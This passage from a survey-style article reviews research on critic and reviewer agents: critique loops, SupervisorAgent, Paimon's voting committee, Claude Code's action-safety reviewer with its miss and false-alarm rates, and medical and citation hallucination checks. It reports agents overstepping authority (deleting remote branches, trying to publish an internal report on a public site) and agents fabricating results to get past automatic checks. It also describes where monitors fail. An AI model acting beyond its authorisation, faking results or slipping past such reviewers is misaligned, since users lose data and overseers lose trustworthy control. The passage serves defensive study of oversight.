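Du and colleagues also replaced good suggestions with random or deliberately bad ones to see how much this would harm the search. Random suggestions lowered AUC by less than 0.005, even when they replaced the good ones in every round. Deliberately bad suggestions lowered it by more than 0.01 on most datasets only once they replaced the good ones in 60 to 90% of rounds.

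The search could tolerate so many bad suggestions because it needed only one to three good rounds out of eight to get close to the best available score. It could waste five rounds (about 63%) if it needed three good ones, or seven (about 88%) if it needed one. Scattered errors therefore do little harm, but a critic that consistently prefers the wrong kind of option can waste nearly every round.

The harm mostly shrank with better critics and longer searches. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within 0.006 of random search on all six datasets where the researchers tried it. Llama-3.3-70B still did worse than random search on five of the six, by up to 0.031. When the 8B critic had 250 options and 20 rounds, its disadvantage on the Adult dataset disappeared.

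It was hard for any critic to be useful in these searches, because even the good suggestions in the tolerance test gained no more than about 0.005 over random choice. The experiment is better evidence that critics can do harm than that they usually do.

### Remedies

Keeping the earlier version is the easiest protection to justify if the orchestrator can measure which version is better. In coding, it can keep the version that passes more tests. For an essay or a legal summary, it has to use a model to choose, and that model may pick the damaged version.

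A system can also use measured scores to decide when to stop following the critic. Du and colleagues tried a rule that made the next choice at random whenever the critic's last suggestion did not beat the best score so far. Averaged over six datasets, the search without the rule ended 0.0054 AUC below random search, and the search with the rule ended 0.0005 above it. The rule did not guarantee a result at least as good as random search on every dataset.

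Limiting the number of rounds reduces the opportunities for damage. When Yang and colleagues allowed the pipeline more rounds of review, accuracy on the first submission rose from 72.8% to 74.8%, but token use rose by about 39% and the share of correct answers spoiled after a false objection rose from about 8% to 18%. In the GPT-4.1 debates on AIME problems, 6.7 of the 8.5 points gained came in the first round. Nilayam and colleagues think a majority vote among the three agents may explain this. One or two rounds seems a reasonable default, with more only when a test or other outside check still fails.

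Modest evidence supports placing the critique where the agent works. Doing so raised final accuracy by 3.8 points over the forced acknowledgement but only 1.1 points over the plain pipeline, while using about 5% more tokens than the latter. An orchestrator can also compare the answers from before and after the critique to detect when nothing has changed, which a written acknowledgement can hide.

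The agents in Yang and colleagues' experiment were poor at deciding which critiques to follow. The pipeline changed its next answer after 33.6% of valid objections and 19.9% of false ones, while the discussion did so after 93.5% of valid objections and 64.8% of false ones. Requiring evidence should help, because a failing test or a worked counterexample would give the child agent something to check before it changed anything. Qiu and Gill improved the quality of reviews by making agents cite code, but none of these experiments measured whether evidence makes the child agent more selective.

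A developer who can retrain the child agent can also teach it to critique and correct its own mistakes. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a student model attempt customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, and purchases in a simulated online store. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, then reviewed every step and, for each mistake, wrote a critique and the action the student should have taken. The training examples kept the mistake in the conversation, followed by a message marking it as wrong, and the student learned to produce the critique and then the corrected action.

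The comparison method removed the mistake and trained the student only on the corrected action. Training on critiques as well raised the success rate in all eight combinations of four student models and two test environments, by an average of 8.4 percentage points. The largest gain, which raised that average considerably, was Nemotron 3 Nano 4B's increase from 31.6% to 58.9% in the online store. The other seven gains ranged from 1.4 to 10.7 points.

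The critiques seem to have mattered more than the corrections. When the mistake stayed in the conversation, students that learned only the critique beat students that learned only the corrected action in all eight combinations, by 5.0 points on average.

The critiques worked better when the critic could see reference information that the student could not, such as the correct actions and the grading criteria. When Zeng and colleagues withheld this information in the customer-service tasks, the success rates of the three smaller students fell by an average of 7.5 points. When the critic had the information, Gemma 4 31B improved by learning from critiques of its own work, from 65.1% to 69.4% in customer service and from 53.1% to 61.0% in the store.

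No critic was present when the trained students took their tests, so the results show that students made fewer mistakes after this training, but not whether they would respond better to a reviewer. Zeng and colleagues mention another method, Critique-Guided Improvement, that addresses this directly by training one model to write critiques and another to revise its actions in response.

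## Reviewing actions during a task, and safety prompts

A revise loop can discard a bad draft but not an action the agent has already taken. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's own use of Claude Code, its coding agent. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a remote code repository. A reviewer that read the agent's report afterwards could have told the user about the deletion but not prevented it.

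A reviewer has to check an irreversible action before the agent takes it, so the agent has to wait. An agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, so these delays add up. Designers usually respond by reviewing only some actions, which makes the rule for choosing them as important as the reviewer's prompt.

### Reviewing selected steps

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, describe SupervisorAgent, a reviewer for systems of several agents. An ordinary program looks at every step and calls the reviewer's language model only if one of these applies:

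- A child agent has handed in its final report.
- The step produced an error.
- The agent may be going in circles. In the main experiment, the program assumed this after five identical tool calls in a row, and also checked at every eighth step.
- A tool returned more than 3,000 characters.

The model then reads the overall task, the agent's subtask and its recent steps, and chooses one of four verdicts. "Approve" lets the agent continue. "Provide guidance" adds a hint to the tool's output. "Correct observation" replaces that output with a shorter or corrected version. "Run verification" sends another agent to check a fact or investigate a bug. The model may not approve a step that produced an error, and it must choose "correct observation" if the only problem is a long output.

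These verdicts come after the step has run, so they can't block it. SupervisorAgent controls what the agent reads next, so it can stop a mistake from spreading but can't prevent an action such as a deletion.

Lin and colleagues tested the reviewer mainly on GAIA, a set of questions requiring web searches, files and other tools. They added it to an existing system called Smolagent, with GPT-4.1 in every role. Accuracy stayed at 50.9%, while token use per question, including the reviewer's own tokens, fell by 29.7%, from about 528,000 to 371,000. Accuracy rose from 19.2% to 26.9% on the hardest questions and fell from 53.5% to 51.2% on the middle level, a difference of two questions in each case.

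Shortening long outputs accounted for nearly half of the token saving and nearly all of the delay. The average time per question rose from 234 to 321 seconds. When Lin and colleagues switched the shortening off, the time was 236 seconds, but the token saving fell to 16%. Switching off the error correction or the guidance lowered accuracy by two to three points, a difference of only four or five questions.

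One GAIA question asks which meat appears in a story that a maker of dog harnesses published on December 8, 2022. The agent was paging through an 82-page blog until the reviewer told it to search for the date instead, and it then found the answer, bacon. Without the reviewer, the system failed. Lin and colleagues attribute this failure to the endless paging, but the unsupervised agent was also searching the website of a different brand, where no search method would have found the story.

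The design has two weaknesses as a defence against hallucination. First, a short, plausible and false statement triggers none of the rules except the occasional eighth-step check, which is meant to catch wasted effort. Second, when the reviewer rewrites a tool's output, it can introduce its own hallucination or leave out something important. Lin and colleagues saw this risk with outputs of more than 200,000 characters.

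### A vote before the job runs

Paimon, the materials simulation system in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, uses the voting committee described in the first section to review its child agents' work. One child agent writes scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the movement of atoms, and the committee checks its jobs before they run and can stop them. For the other child agents, the committee votes when the agent tries to finish its subtask. A full simulation in the paper takes about twelve hours on a graphics processor, so a few extra model calls take little time by comparison.

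Both reviewers read the child agent's whole history. They vote Pass if the agent followed the instruction and they see no errors, Concern if something might be wrong (for example, the agent never opened its output files before reporting), and Reject if there is a definite error. They vote Malicious if the agent knows its task has failed and fabricates results to get past the automatic checks.

A single Reject sends the work back, but Concerns alone do so only if they make up more than half of the votes. With two reviewers, one Concern and one Pass therefore let the work through. After a Malicious vote, the child agent gets no critique and no chance to revise. The program can wipe the agent's memory and restart the subtask, by default only once.

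The committee is mainly meant to catch silent errors, where a simulation finishes normally but produces believable, wrong numbers. To measure the committee's effect, the researchers generated 100 scripts for each version of the LAMMPS agent and had a model grade them against a checklist. Human experts graded 50 scripts separately and agreed with the model on all of them.

| | Thermal conductivity | Copper deposition |
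|---|---|---|
| Agent that can look up the manual | 42% | 0% |
| With a model that annotates the manual | 72% | 19% |
| With the annotator and the committee | 95% | 34% |

*Share of scripts that were correct.*

In the thermal conductivity task, the agent often left out an option that the heat calculation needs. The script still ran, so no error message revealed the problem. The committee checked the script against the manual and sent it back, naming the missing option, which the agent then added.

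The committee also helped in a longer task, calculating how fast lithium ions move through a battery's electrolyte. Among runs that reached the last stage, the share that reported a wrong value within a factor of two of the correct one fell from 17.8% to 7.5%.

Some of these gains may come from using a better model, since the committee ran on GPT-5 and the child agents it reviewed ran on the smaller GPT-5-mini. Using GPT-5.4 in every role raised the copper result further, from 34% to 64%. Both committee members also used the same model, so they probably missed many of the same errors.

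When the researchers ran the whole lithium task 30 times with the committee in place, four runs still ended in silent errors. In one, the orchestrator didn't tell the user that the result had not settled to a reliable value. The committee couldn't have caught this because it reviews only the child agents.

### A critic in a copy of the environment

Reviewers that only read an agent's history can mistake a long list of actions for success, as the AppWorld results in the first section showed. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) let a critic inspect the actual state of the apps without putting that state at risk. After a chosen step, the program copies the environment, and the critic works inside the copy. The critic is the agent's own model with new instructions.

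The critic's instructions are to stop pursuing the original task and verify the work so far. It may take as many steps as it needs, but it may only read. It writes a critique under four headings (requirements, truthfulness, blocker and problem) and ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect. If the verdict is "correct", the agent continues. If it is "incorrect", the critic adds a better next step and the agent is instructed to run it, so the prompt is not critique-only.

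Li and colleagues tested the critic and three other kinds of help at every step but the last of 1,864 recorded runs, which took about 82,000 reruns. They used the results to train a monitor that uses signs of uncertainty in the agent's output to decide when to step in. The table shows the results for one of the two agents, Gemma 4 31B. "Failure notes" means advice from a model that had a list of mistakes the agent made on other tasks, but no copy of the environment.

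| | AppWorld (everyday apps) | ALFWorld (household tasks) | WebShop (online shopping) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without help | 69.0 | 74.5 | 66.7 |
| Critic, during the run | +0.2 | +2.7 | +4.2 |
| Critic, after rewinding a finished run | +2.2 | +5.6 | +5.1 |
| Failure notes, during the run | +4.6 | +8.1 | +5.8 |
| Failure notes, after rewinding a finished run | +4.5 | +10.7 | +5.5 |

The critic did better when the program could finish a run, go back to the most promising step and try again from there. A simulator allows this, but an agent that has sent an email or paid for an order can't go back. The gains during a run are therefore a better guide to real use, and on AppWorld the critic produced almost no gain during the run.

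Failure notes beat the critic in every column, even though the critic could inspect the apps. When the program rewound Gemma's ALFWorld runs and continued without advice, it achieved about half of the 10.7-point gain seen with failure notes. Retrying probably accounts for some of the critic's gains too.

Intervening can also harm a run that was going well. On AppWorld, all four kinds of help lowered the scores of otherwise successful runs when given at a random step. On a scale where full success is 1, the average loss was as high as 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for the other agent, Qwen3.6 35B. Li and colleagues therefore capped the share of successful runs the monitor may disturb, at a value between 5% and 30%.

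In AppWorld runs that could be saved, stepping in helped most around the middle of the run, but a model judging in hindsight usually placed the first error in the last third. A reviewer that waits for a visible error may therefore be too late to do much good.

### What a safety prompt contains

In these three designs, the reviewer mostly judges whether the work is going well, whereas a safety prompt has it judge whether an output or action is allowed. A safety prompt needs a written policy, the output or action to judge, the permitted verdicts, and a rule for doubtful cases.

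OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) covers two open-weight models that OpenAI trained specifically to label content under whatever policy the developer supplies. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* shows a simple setup in which the policy is the system prompt and the reply must end in either VIOLATION or SAFE. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for cases where speed matters less than good, explainable labels, which makes them better suited to reviewing finished text than to checking every action of a busy agent.

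Claude Code's action reviewer has a longer prompt, with all four parts:

- **Policy.** More than twenty rules list what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and skipping safeguards on systems that other people use. There are also exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists. Users can add rules and name the servers they trust.
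- **Action.** The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It has to judge what an action would really do, so if the agent writes commands to a file and runs the file, the reviewer judges the commands.
- **Verdicts.** The reviewer can allow the action or block it.
- **Doubtful cases.** Anything the agent decides for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an order.

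The last part is the hardest to write, according to Anthropic, because an action can serve the user's goal without having the user's permission.

### Accurate work that isn't allowed

An output can pass an accuracy check but fail a safety check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from inside the company. Claude Code couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked the action. Publishing the report would have leaked it, even if every sentence in it was true.

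An output can also be wrong without breaking a safety rule, such as a contract summary that gives a notice period of 60 days instead of 30, or a simulation script with a missing option. A developer who wants to catch both errors and safety violations needs a prompt for each.

The two reviewers also need different information. An accuracy reviewer has to see what the agent's tools returned, or it can't compare the agent's claims with the evidence. Claude Code's safety reviewer doesn't see tool outputs or the agent's own messages, because either can contain attempts to influence the reviewer. When Anthropic included this material, the reviewer also got worse at spotting actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

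When the user's messages were also removed, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it was too strict and blocked things that users had plainly requested.

A safety reviewer that isn't shown the tool outputs will miss some hallucinations, however well it follows its policy. If the agent tries to cancel a computing job called abc123, a name the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. Paimon's committee, by contrast, reads the agent's history, since it could hardly recognise fabricated results without it.

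A child agent gets its instructions from the orchestrator, but to a reviewer they look like the user's own request, so everything seems authorised. Claude Code therefore runs one check when the orchestrator hands out a task, while it can still compare the task with what the user said, and another when the child agent returns its results. The first check can refuse the handover, but the second only attaches a warning to the results.

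### Miss rates and false alarms

Claude Code limits the delay by letting many actions through without review, including reading and searching files and editing files inside the project folder. Other actions go to a quick first stage, which answers yes or no without reasoning and is told to block when unsure. If it flags an action, a second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding.

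| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Number of actions tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

The second stage can only reverse blocks, so it had to increase the misses, but it also removed about 95% of the false alarms. The 17% figure is the most relevant, but it comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

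In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried to fix this with different wording but found none whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Rajasekaran's early evaluator had a similar weakness, since it identified real faults and then found reasons to dismiss them.

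Because dangerous actions are rare, many blocks will still be mistaken even with so few false alarms. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, only about one block in six would be justified. But a mistaken block does little harm here. The agent learns the reason and usually finds another way, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program hands the decision to a person.

The person may not do better. In a later study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary permission requests. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

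They might have been more careful with their own projects. Still, real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, which suggests that many don't read them.

The safety company Apollo Research also tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository was public, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic published no false-alarm rate with this result or with the 89% figure, so the reviewer may have become stricter as well as more accurate.

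OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer called Auto-review. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and OpenAI says the reviewer judges only requests to act outside it. In a sample of OpenAI's internal use from March 2026, Auto-review approved 99.1% of these requests. Of all actions, including those inside the sandbox, 99.93% went ahead, which implies that about 8% needed review.

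Users had approved the requests in the sample, so the false-alarm rate seems to be at most about 0.9%. It may be lower, because users approve some things they shouldn't. The approval rate doesn't measure misses, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. OpenAI tests for misses separately with synthetic cases, because its traffic contains too few dangerous actions.

An outside test of Claude Code found much higher error rates than Anthropic's. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review*, a second-hand summary, the testers wrote 128 scenarios that varied in how much an action could affect and how risky the setting was. Claude Code failed to block 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). The testers designed these cases to be difficult, so the rates don't carry over to everyday work.

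The published rates imply that the 115 misses had two causes. The reviewer wrongly allowed 64 of the actions, and the other 51 were of kinds that Claude Code allows without review, such as edits inside the project folder. A better safety prompt could have caught some of the 64, but catching the other 51 would have required a different rule about which actions to review.

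## Hallucination measured before and after review

Researchers have tested how well reviewer agents catch hallucinations with nothing to consult, with the ability to search a database or run a program, and with access to clinical guidelines. Only some of these experiments measure hallucination before and after review. The others measure how many hallucinations a reviewer finds, or how many of its flags are correct.

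### Reviewers with nothing to consult

Kwartler, Berman and Aqrawi (2024), in *Good Parenting is all you need*, ran an early direct test. They told seven models to "Write a blog about the Danish artist Flipfloppidy", a person they had made up. A reviewer model checked the post for hallucinations, and the writer could then revise it. Every model reviewed posts by all seven, including its own. They ran each of the 49 pairings 100 times, for a total of 4,900 runs.

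Most of the models wrote about Flipfloppidy, an invented person, as if the person were real. Llama3-70b flagged the invention in 98% of cases and revised its own posts after criticism in 86%. Mixtral-8x7b flagged it in 55% and revised its posts in 46%. Gemma-7b did worst and flagged nothing in several pairings.

This was an easy test because every post was about the same invented person, so flagging it was always correct. A reviewer that flagged every artist it didn't recognize would have scored 100%. Kwartler and colleagues would have needed posts about a real but obscure Danish artist to rule this out. They had none, so the experiment doesn't measure the false-rejection rate.

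It is also unclear what counts as a successful revision. GPT-4o dropped Flipfloppidy and wrote about Asger Jorn, a real Danish painter. GPT-4 Turbo kept Flipfloppidy but presented the post as fiction, and the paper lists this as a success. Gemma-7b also kept its invention and called it fiction, but the paper treats that as a failure because little else had changed. A story labelled as fiction is not strictly a hallucination, but it doesn't help someone who wanted facts about an artist. The 86% therefore can't be read as the share of posts that became accurate.

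*HALLMARK*, the test of citation checkers, provides the missing control because it mixes real citations with false ones. Some of its checkers are language models that judge each citation from memory alone. In a September 2026 run, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the false citations and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% and wrongly flagged 16.1%. GPT-5.4, tested in May, caught 76.7% and wrongly flagged 22.8%.

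Small open models flagged more than 95% of all the entries, real or false. They would have looked excellent in the Flipfloppidy experiment.

Some papers in the benchmark are real but hard to find, like the obscure artist. Its makers audited their labels and reclassified 27 papers as real. Sonnet had flagged 19 of these as hallucinated and Opus had flagged 8. The two models look almost equal on the benchmark as a whole, but Sonnet seems more likely to flag a hard-to-find paper as hallucinated.

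Most models caught nearly all of the crudest fakes, such as citations to conferences that don't exist. They did worst on real papers with the wrong authors and on titles that differed from a real one by a word or two. Catching these errors from memory requires exact knowledge of the real paper.

A reviewer's accuracy may decline over time. Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of real citations in May and more than twice that share in September. The researchers attribute the change to drift in the hosted service that runs the model. A developer who relies for months on a single measurement could therefore underestimate the reviewer's errors.

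How useful such a reviewer is depends on which model wrote the reference list. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four academic fields and looked them up in three publication databases. The share with no match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates may be a little high, since a web search found that 8 of 75 references flagged as invented were real.

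Suppose GPT-5-mini writes 100 references, about 11 of them invented, and Opus 4.7 reviews them from memory with its September error rates. Opus would reject about 10 of the invented references and 14 of the genuine ones. The share of invented references would fall from 11.4% to about 1.4%, and 43% of the rejections would be correct. That precision is much higher than it would be at a conference where only 2% of citations are invented. These estimates are rough because many of the false citations in *HALLMARK* are altered versions of real ones, and a model's natural inventions may be easier or harder to spot.

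### Agreement between models

An orchestrator could also screen citations without consulting a database by checking whether they recur across models or across attempts. Naser found that when at least three of the ten models cited the same work, it existed 95.6% of the time. When one model cited a work at least twice in three attempts at the same prompt, it existed 88.9% of the time. Models are most likely to agree on famous works, so this screening would also reject genuine but little-known ones.

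Agreement works less well for whole explanations. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) compared single models with three kinds of group. In the first, a moderator kept only conclusions that at least two of three "specialists" supported. In the second, three agents debated for two rounds. In the third, three agents wrote answers, three more revised them and a last one combined the results. Each group used copies of one model, and none had a reviewer that only criticized.

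The researchers split each explanation into individual claims and had another model, Gemma 4 31B, judge them. Its verdicts matched those of two human annotators about as well as the annotators matched each other. For medical exam questions, the judge had a human-written explanation and a library of 346,691 medical passages, neither of which the agents had.

| | Single model | Panel with moderator | Debate | Write, revise, combine |
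|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.3% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.7% | 32.6% | 35.1% | 32.5% |

*Share of claims in explanations of exam answers that were hallucinated.*

These rates are upper limits, because claims that the judge could neither confirm nor refute counted as fabricated, so the direction of the effect is more informative. The researchers compared each of three groups with a single model, using four models and three clinical tasks, for 36 comparisons in total. Hallucination clearly fell in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and clearly rose in eight, all with the other models. Task scores improved in 23 of the 36, so a developer who tracked only correct answers could easily conclude that the group was also more truthful.

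Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made almost no difference, but replacing only the last agent with GPT-5.4-mini, which combined the answers of six Llama-3.2-3B agents, cut the share of claims that contradicted the references from 14.8% to 4.4%. GPT-5.4-mini working alone had a rate of 4.2%, so the Llama agents' answers did not help lower it. Xiang and colleagues saw much the same when a strong model reviewed a weaker one's code.

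### Looking references up

A reference is one of the easiest things to check, because it either matches a published work or it doesn't. Even so, giving a reviewer access to databases can make it reject more valid references. In *HALLMARK*, GPT-5.1 caught 83.7% of false citations from memory and 96.7% when it could search three databases, but its false-rejection rate rose from 41.1% to 47.8%. Sonnet 4.6's false-rejection rate rose more, from 12.7% in the May run to 43.1% when it could call a citation-checking program.

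The models tended to flag a citation as soon as one search found no match. None of the databases is complete, so a real paper is often missing from at least one. The researchers recommend flagging a citation only if no source lists it or if a source contradicts its details, and sending the remaining doubtful cases to a person.

The arrangement described earlier, in which a program checks every citation and a model reviews only the uncertain ones, avoids most of this damage. With Sonnet 4.6 as the model, it caught 99.0% of false citations and wrongly flagged 3.7% of real ones, though these are again best-case figures.

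Researchers also disagree about what counts as a hallucinated citation. Some would include a real paper listed with the wrong conference name, while others would call that a mistake. When flags on such entries were counted as false positives, the program alone ranked above the program combined with a model.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) counted a web link as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this measure, deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their links, while models with an ordinary web search invented 4.8%. Of the two deep research agents, Google's invented 13.3% and OpenAI's 3.5%.

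The researchers then tested a remedy on three models with ordinary web search rather than on the deep research agents. Each model answered 435 questions with access to *urlhealth*, an 83-line program that reports whether a link works, and could replace any link that failed.

| | Without the link checker | With the link checker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
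| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

*Share of links that did not work.*

These reductions are among the largest in any experiment on review, and they required no second model. The program identified dead links, and the writer acted on that information. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, often failed to act on it. It proposed the same dead links again in as many as 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links still didn't work.

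The remaining error is probably larger than the table shows. The checker couldn't classify 10 to 20% of the links, often because sites blocked automated visits. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of these links in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, another 1 to 2% of all links would be dead.

GPT-5.1 also cited only about 11 links per question in this test, compared with 46 in the researchers' larger survey, so some of its improvement may have come from citing less. A model can delete a dead link but keep the unsupported claim, and this would count as a success in the test.

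A working link also doesn't show that the page supports the claim, so a check that only tests links can miss many false citations. One checker in *HALLMARK* tests only whether a citation's DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, leads anywhere. It wrongly flagged 4.3% of real citations but found only 21.8% of the false ones. Many false citations have no DOI or carry a real one that belongs to another paper.

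### Checking papers and programs

Research agents can invent results as well as references. *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) compared three systems that run machine learning experiments and write papers about them. Four models flagged possible hallucinations in the finished papers, and three human evaluators then examined 270 of the flags.

| Type of hallucination flagged | Flags examined | Confirmed by people |
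|---|---|---|
| Method that differs from what the system did | 102 | 90.2% |
| Faked results | 85 | 75.3% |
| Mathematical error | 21 | 71.4% |
| Nonexistent citation | 62 | 51.6% |
| All | 270 | 75.2% |

The differences make sense given what the models could see. The benchmark's judges receive the code, result files and logs along with the paper, so they can compare the described method with the program that ran. None of this material shows whether a cited paper exists. The judges probably had to rely on memory to check citations, and nearly half of their accusations about them were wrong.

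The human verdicts are open to dispute, since a fourth evaluator rechecked 90 of the flags and agreed with the first verdict on 69. The check also covers only what the models flagged, so it measures precision but not recall.

These flags came after the papers were complete and did not change them. *YouRA* includes a reviewer that compares its draft with the project's records, but Woo and colleagues did not test the system with only that reviewer removed. After correcting the flag counts for precision, they estimated 317 hallucinations in *YouRA*'s papers, 429 in one rival's and 298 in the other's. The difference between *YouRA* and the second rival was not statistically significant.

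Coding agents most often get their evidence from tests they run themselves. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents that checked their own work on command-line tasks, without a separate reviewer. The researchers found the point at which the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the system as it was then, and ran the benchmark's official tests to see whether the solution was right before the agent began checking it.

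The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases. When they reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. But they missed 38.6% of the wrong solutions and repaired only 49.4% of the errors they had correctly detected. When they found no problem, the solution was right only 51.5% of the time, so an agent that reports "all tests pass" on such a task is about as likely to be wrong as right.

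How often an error report or a clean result is right depends on how hard the tasks were. The published averages imply that only about 31% of first solutions were correct. If a better agent got 90% right at the first attempt, and its checks had the same recall and false-rejection rate, an error report would be right only about 40% of the time, but a clean result would be right about 95% of the time. The 38.6% of errors that the checks missed is the better guide to the quality of the checking.

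Accuracy still rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first solution and the last, making this one of the more successful cases of self-correction. Unlike the older models in Huang and colleagues' experiments, these agents had a computer whose output could show that they were wrong.

Luo and colleagues also trained three models to check solutions better. Each model wrote a solution, and a stronger model took over to test and repair it. The weaker models then learned from the successful examples, and their success rates rose by 9.7 to 16.9 points. Learning from the stronger model's complete runs helped less, probably because the stronger model makes different mistakes from the ones the weaker models have to find.

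### Medical answers

The clearest evidence that access to sources helps a reviewer reduce hallucination comes from *VeriSim* (2026), in which a language model plays a patient to test medical AI. Without a verifier, 24.2% of the simulated patient's replies included symptoms that did not belong to its diagnosis. A verifier with only a prompt lowered this to 17.8%. A verifier that could also consult the Unified Medical Language System, a large database of medical terms, lowered it to 6.7%.

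The database therefore accounts for about 11 of the 17.5 points gained. The prompt-only verifier let through symptoms that sounded plausible but did not fit the patient's condition. Consulting the database lowered realism by 3.1%. The verifier and the simulated patient were the same model, so some of the remaining errors could be ones it makes in both roles.

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) looked much more closely at the reviewer's mistakes in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. They had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, split each answer into single claims and compared them with passages from the European Society of Cardiology guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote any claim that the passages seemed to refute, for up to three rounds. They tested four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three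 times, which produced 1,920 final answers.

The researchers then audited every claim that GPT-4.1-mini had rejected on the first pass. Of the 606 rejected claims, 284 (47%) contradicted the guidelines, and a practising internist confirmed these contradictions. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, 50 were correct according to some other source, and 37 followed a different version of the guidelines. Counting every rejection as a hallucination would have given about twice as many hallucinations as the audit found.

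Review reduced the number of hallucinated claims from 284 to 49, or by 83%. The paper concludes that review reduced hallucinated content by roughly a factor of ten, leaving genuine errors in 32 final answers (1.7%). That overstates the reduction because it compares 284 claims with 32 answers, and one answer can contain several wrong claims.

A more serious problem is that the 49 errors all come from claims that the reviewer was still rejecting at the end, so the count omits errors in claims it had accepted. To estimate these, the internist judged 100 accepted claims without seeing the reviewer's verdicts and found five wrong. One gave 175 beats per minute as a threshold that the guideline sets at 170. Masimov and colleagues adjusted for how they had chosen the sample and estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274.

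Including those errors gives a much smaller improvement. The answers would have contained about 736 wrong claims before review, of which the reviewer caught 39%. If the accepted errors stayed in the answers, about 500 would have remained at the end. The share of checked claims that were wrong would have fallen from 4.9% to 3.4%, a reduction of about a third. Because this estimate is based on only five errors, the true reduction could plausibly be between a fifth and three-fifths.

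Review also introduced errors. Of the 49 wrong claims, 17 came from the rewriting. Counting claims repeated across runs only once, the researchers found that the reviewer had wrongly rejected 75 claims that agreed with the guidelines, and that GPT-5.4 had turned 15 of these into errors.

However, it fully corrected 38 of the 59 distinct hallucinations (64%). This is far better than Yang and colleagues' mathematics pipeline did, perhaps because an objection that cites the guideline may already contain the correct number.

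A stronger reviewer would have helped somewhat. GPT-5.4 reviewed the 606 claims that the first reviewer had rejected, using the same passages, and rejected 383 of them. About 61% of those rejections were right, compared with 47% for the first reviewer, but GPT-5.4 accepted 50 of the 284 real hallucinations. It also disputed 11 of 300 claims that the first reviewer had accepted. The internist found that 3 of those 11 claims were wrong, compared with 2 of 89 that both models had accepted, so it makes sense to have a doctor check claims on which the reviewers disagree.

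Jang and colleagues tested whether models could correct their errors once these were pointed out. They showed each model the statements that their judge had flagged in its explanation, along with the type of error and, for exam questions, the reference the statement had been checked against. GPT-5.4-mini cut the share of claims contradicted by the references from 4.2% to 2.0%, while Llama-3.2-3B showed no measurable improvement. The same judge flagged the errors and scored the new versions, so some of GPT-5.4-mini's gain may reflect a better fit to that judge's standards.

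Other medical results are harder to attribute to review. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports a hallucination rate of 20.6% for a group of agents advising on strokes, compared with 33.6% for a single model. The whole system differed between the two conditions, so the result doesn't show how much adding only a reviewer would have reduced hallucination.

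### Summaries

Trials that add or remove a reviewer in summarisation tend to measure something other than hallucination, although the task should suit reviewers well because the source is always available. *RESUM* (Sonali, Varshney and Ekbal, 2026) describes a system for summarising meetings in answer to a question. A planner chooses which parts of the transcript to read, a retriever extracts passages, a summariser writes the summary, and a critique agent accepts it or sends it back with feedback. In one example, the critique agent rejected a summary because the planner had asked for a part of the meeting that did not exist.

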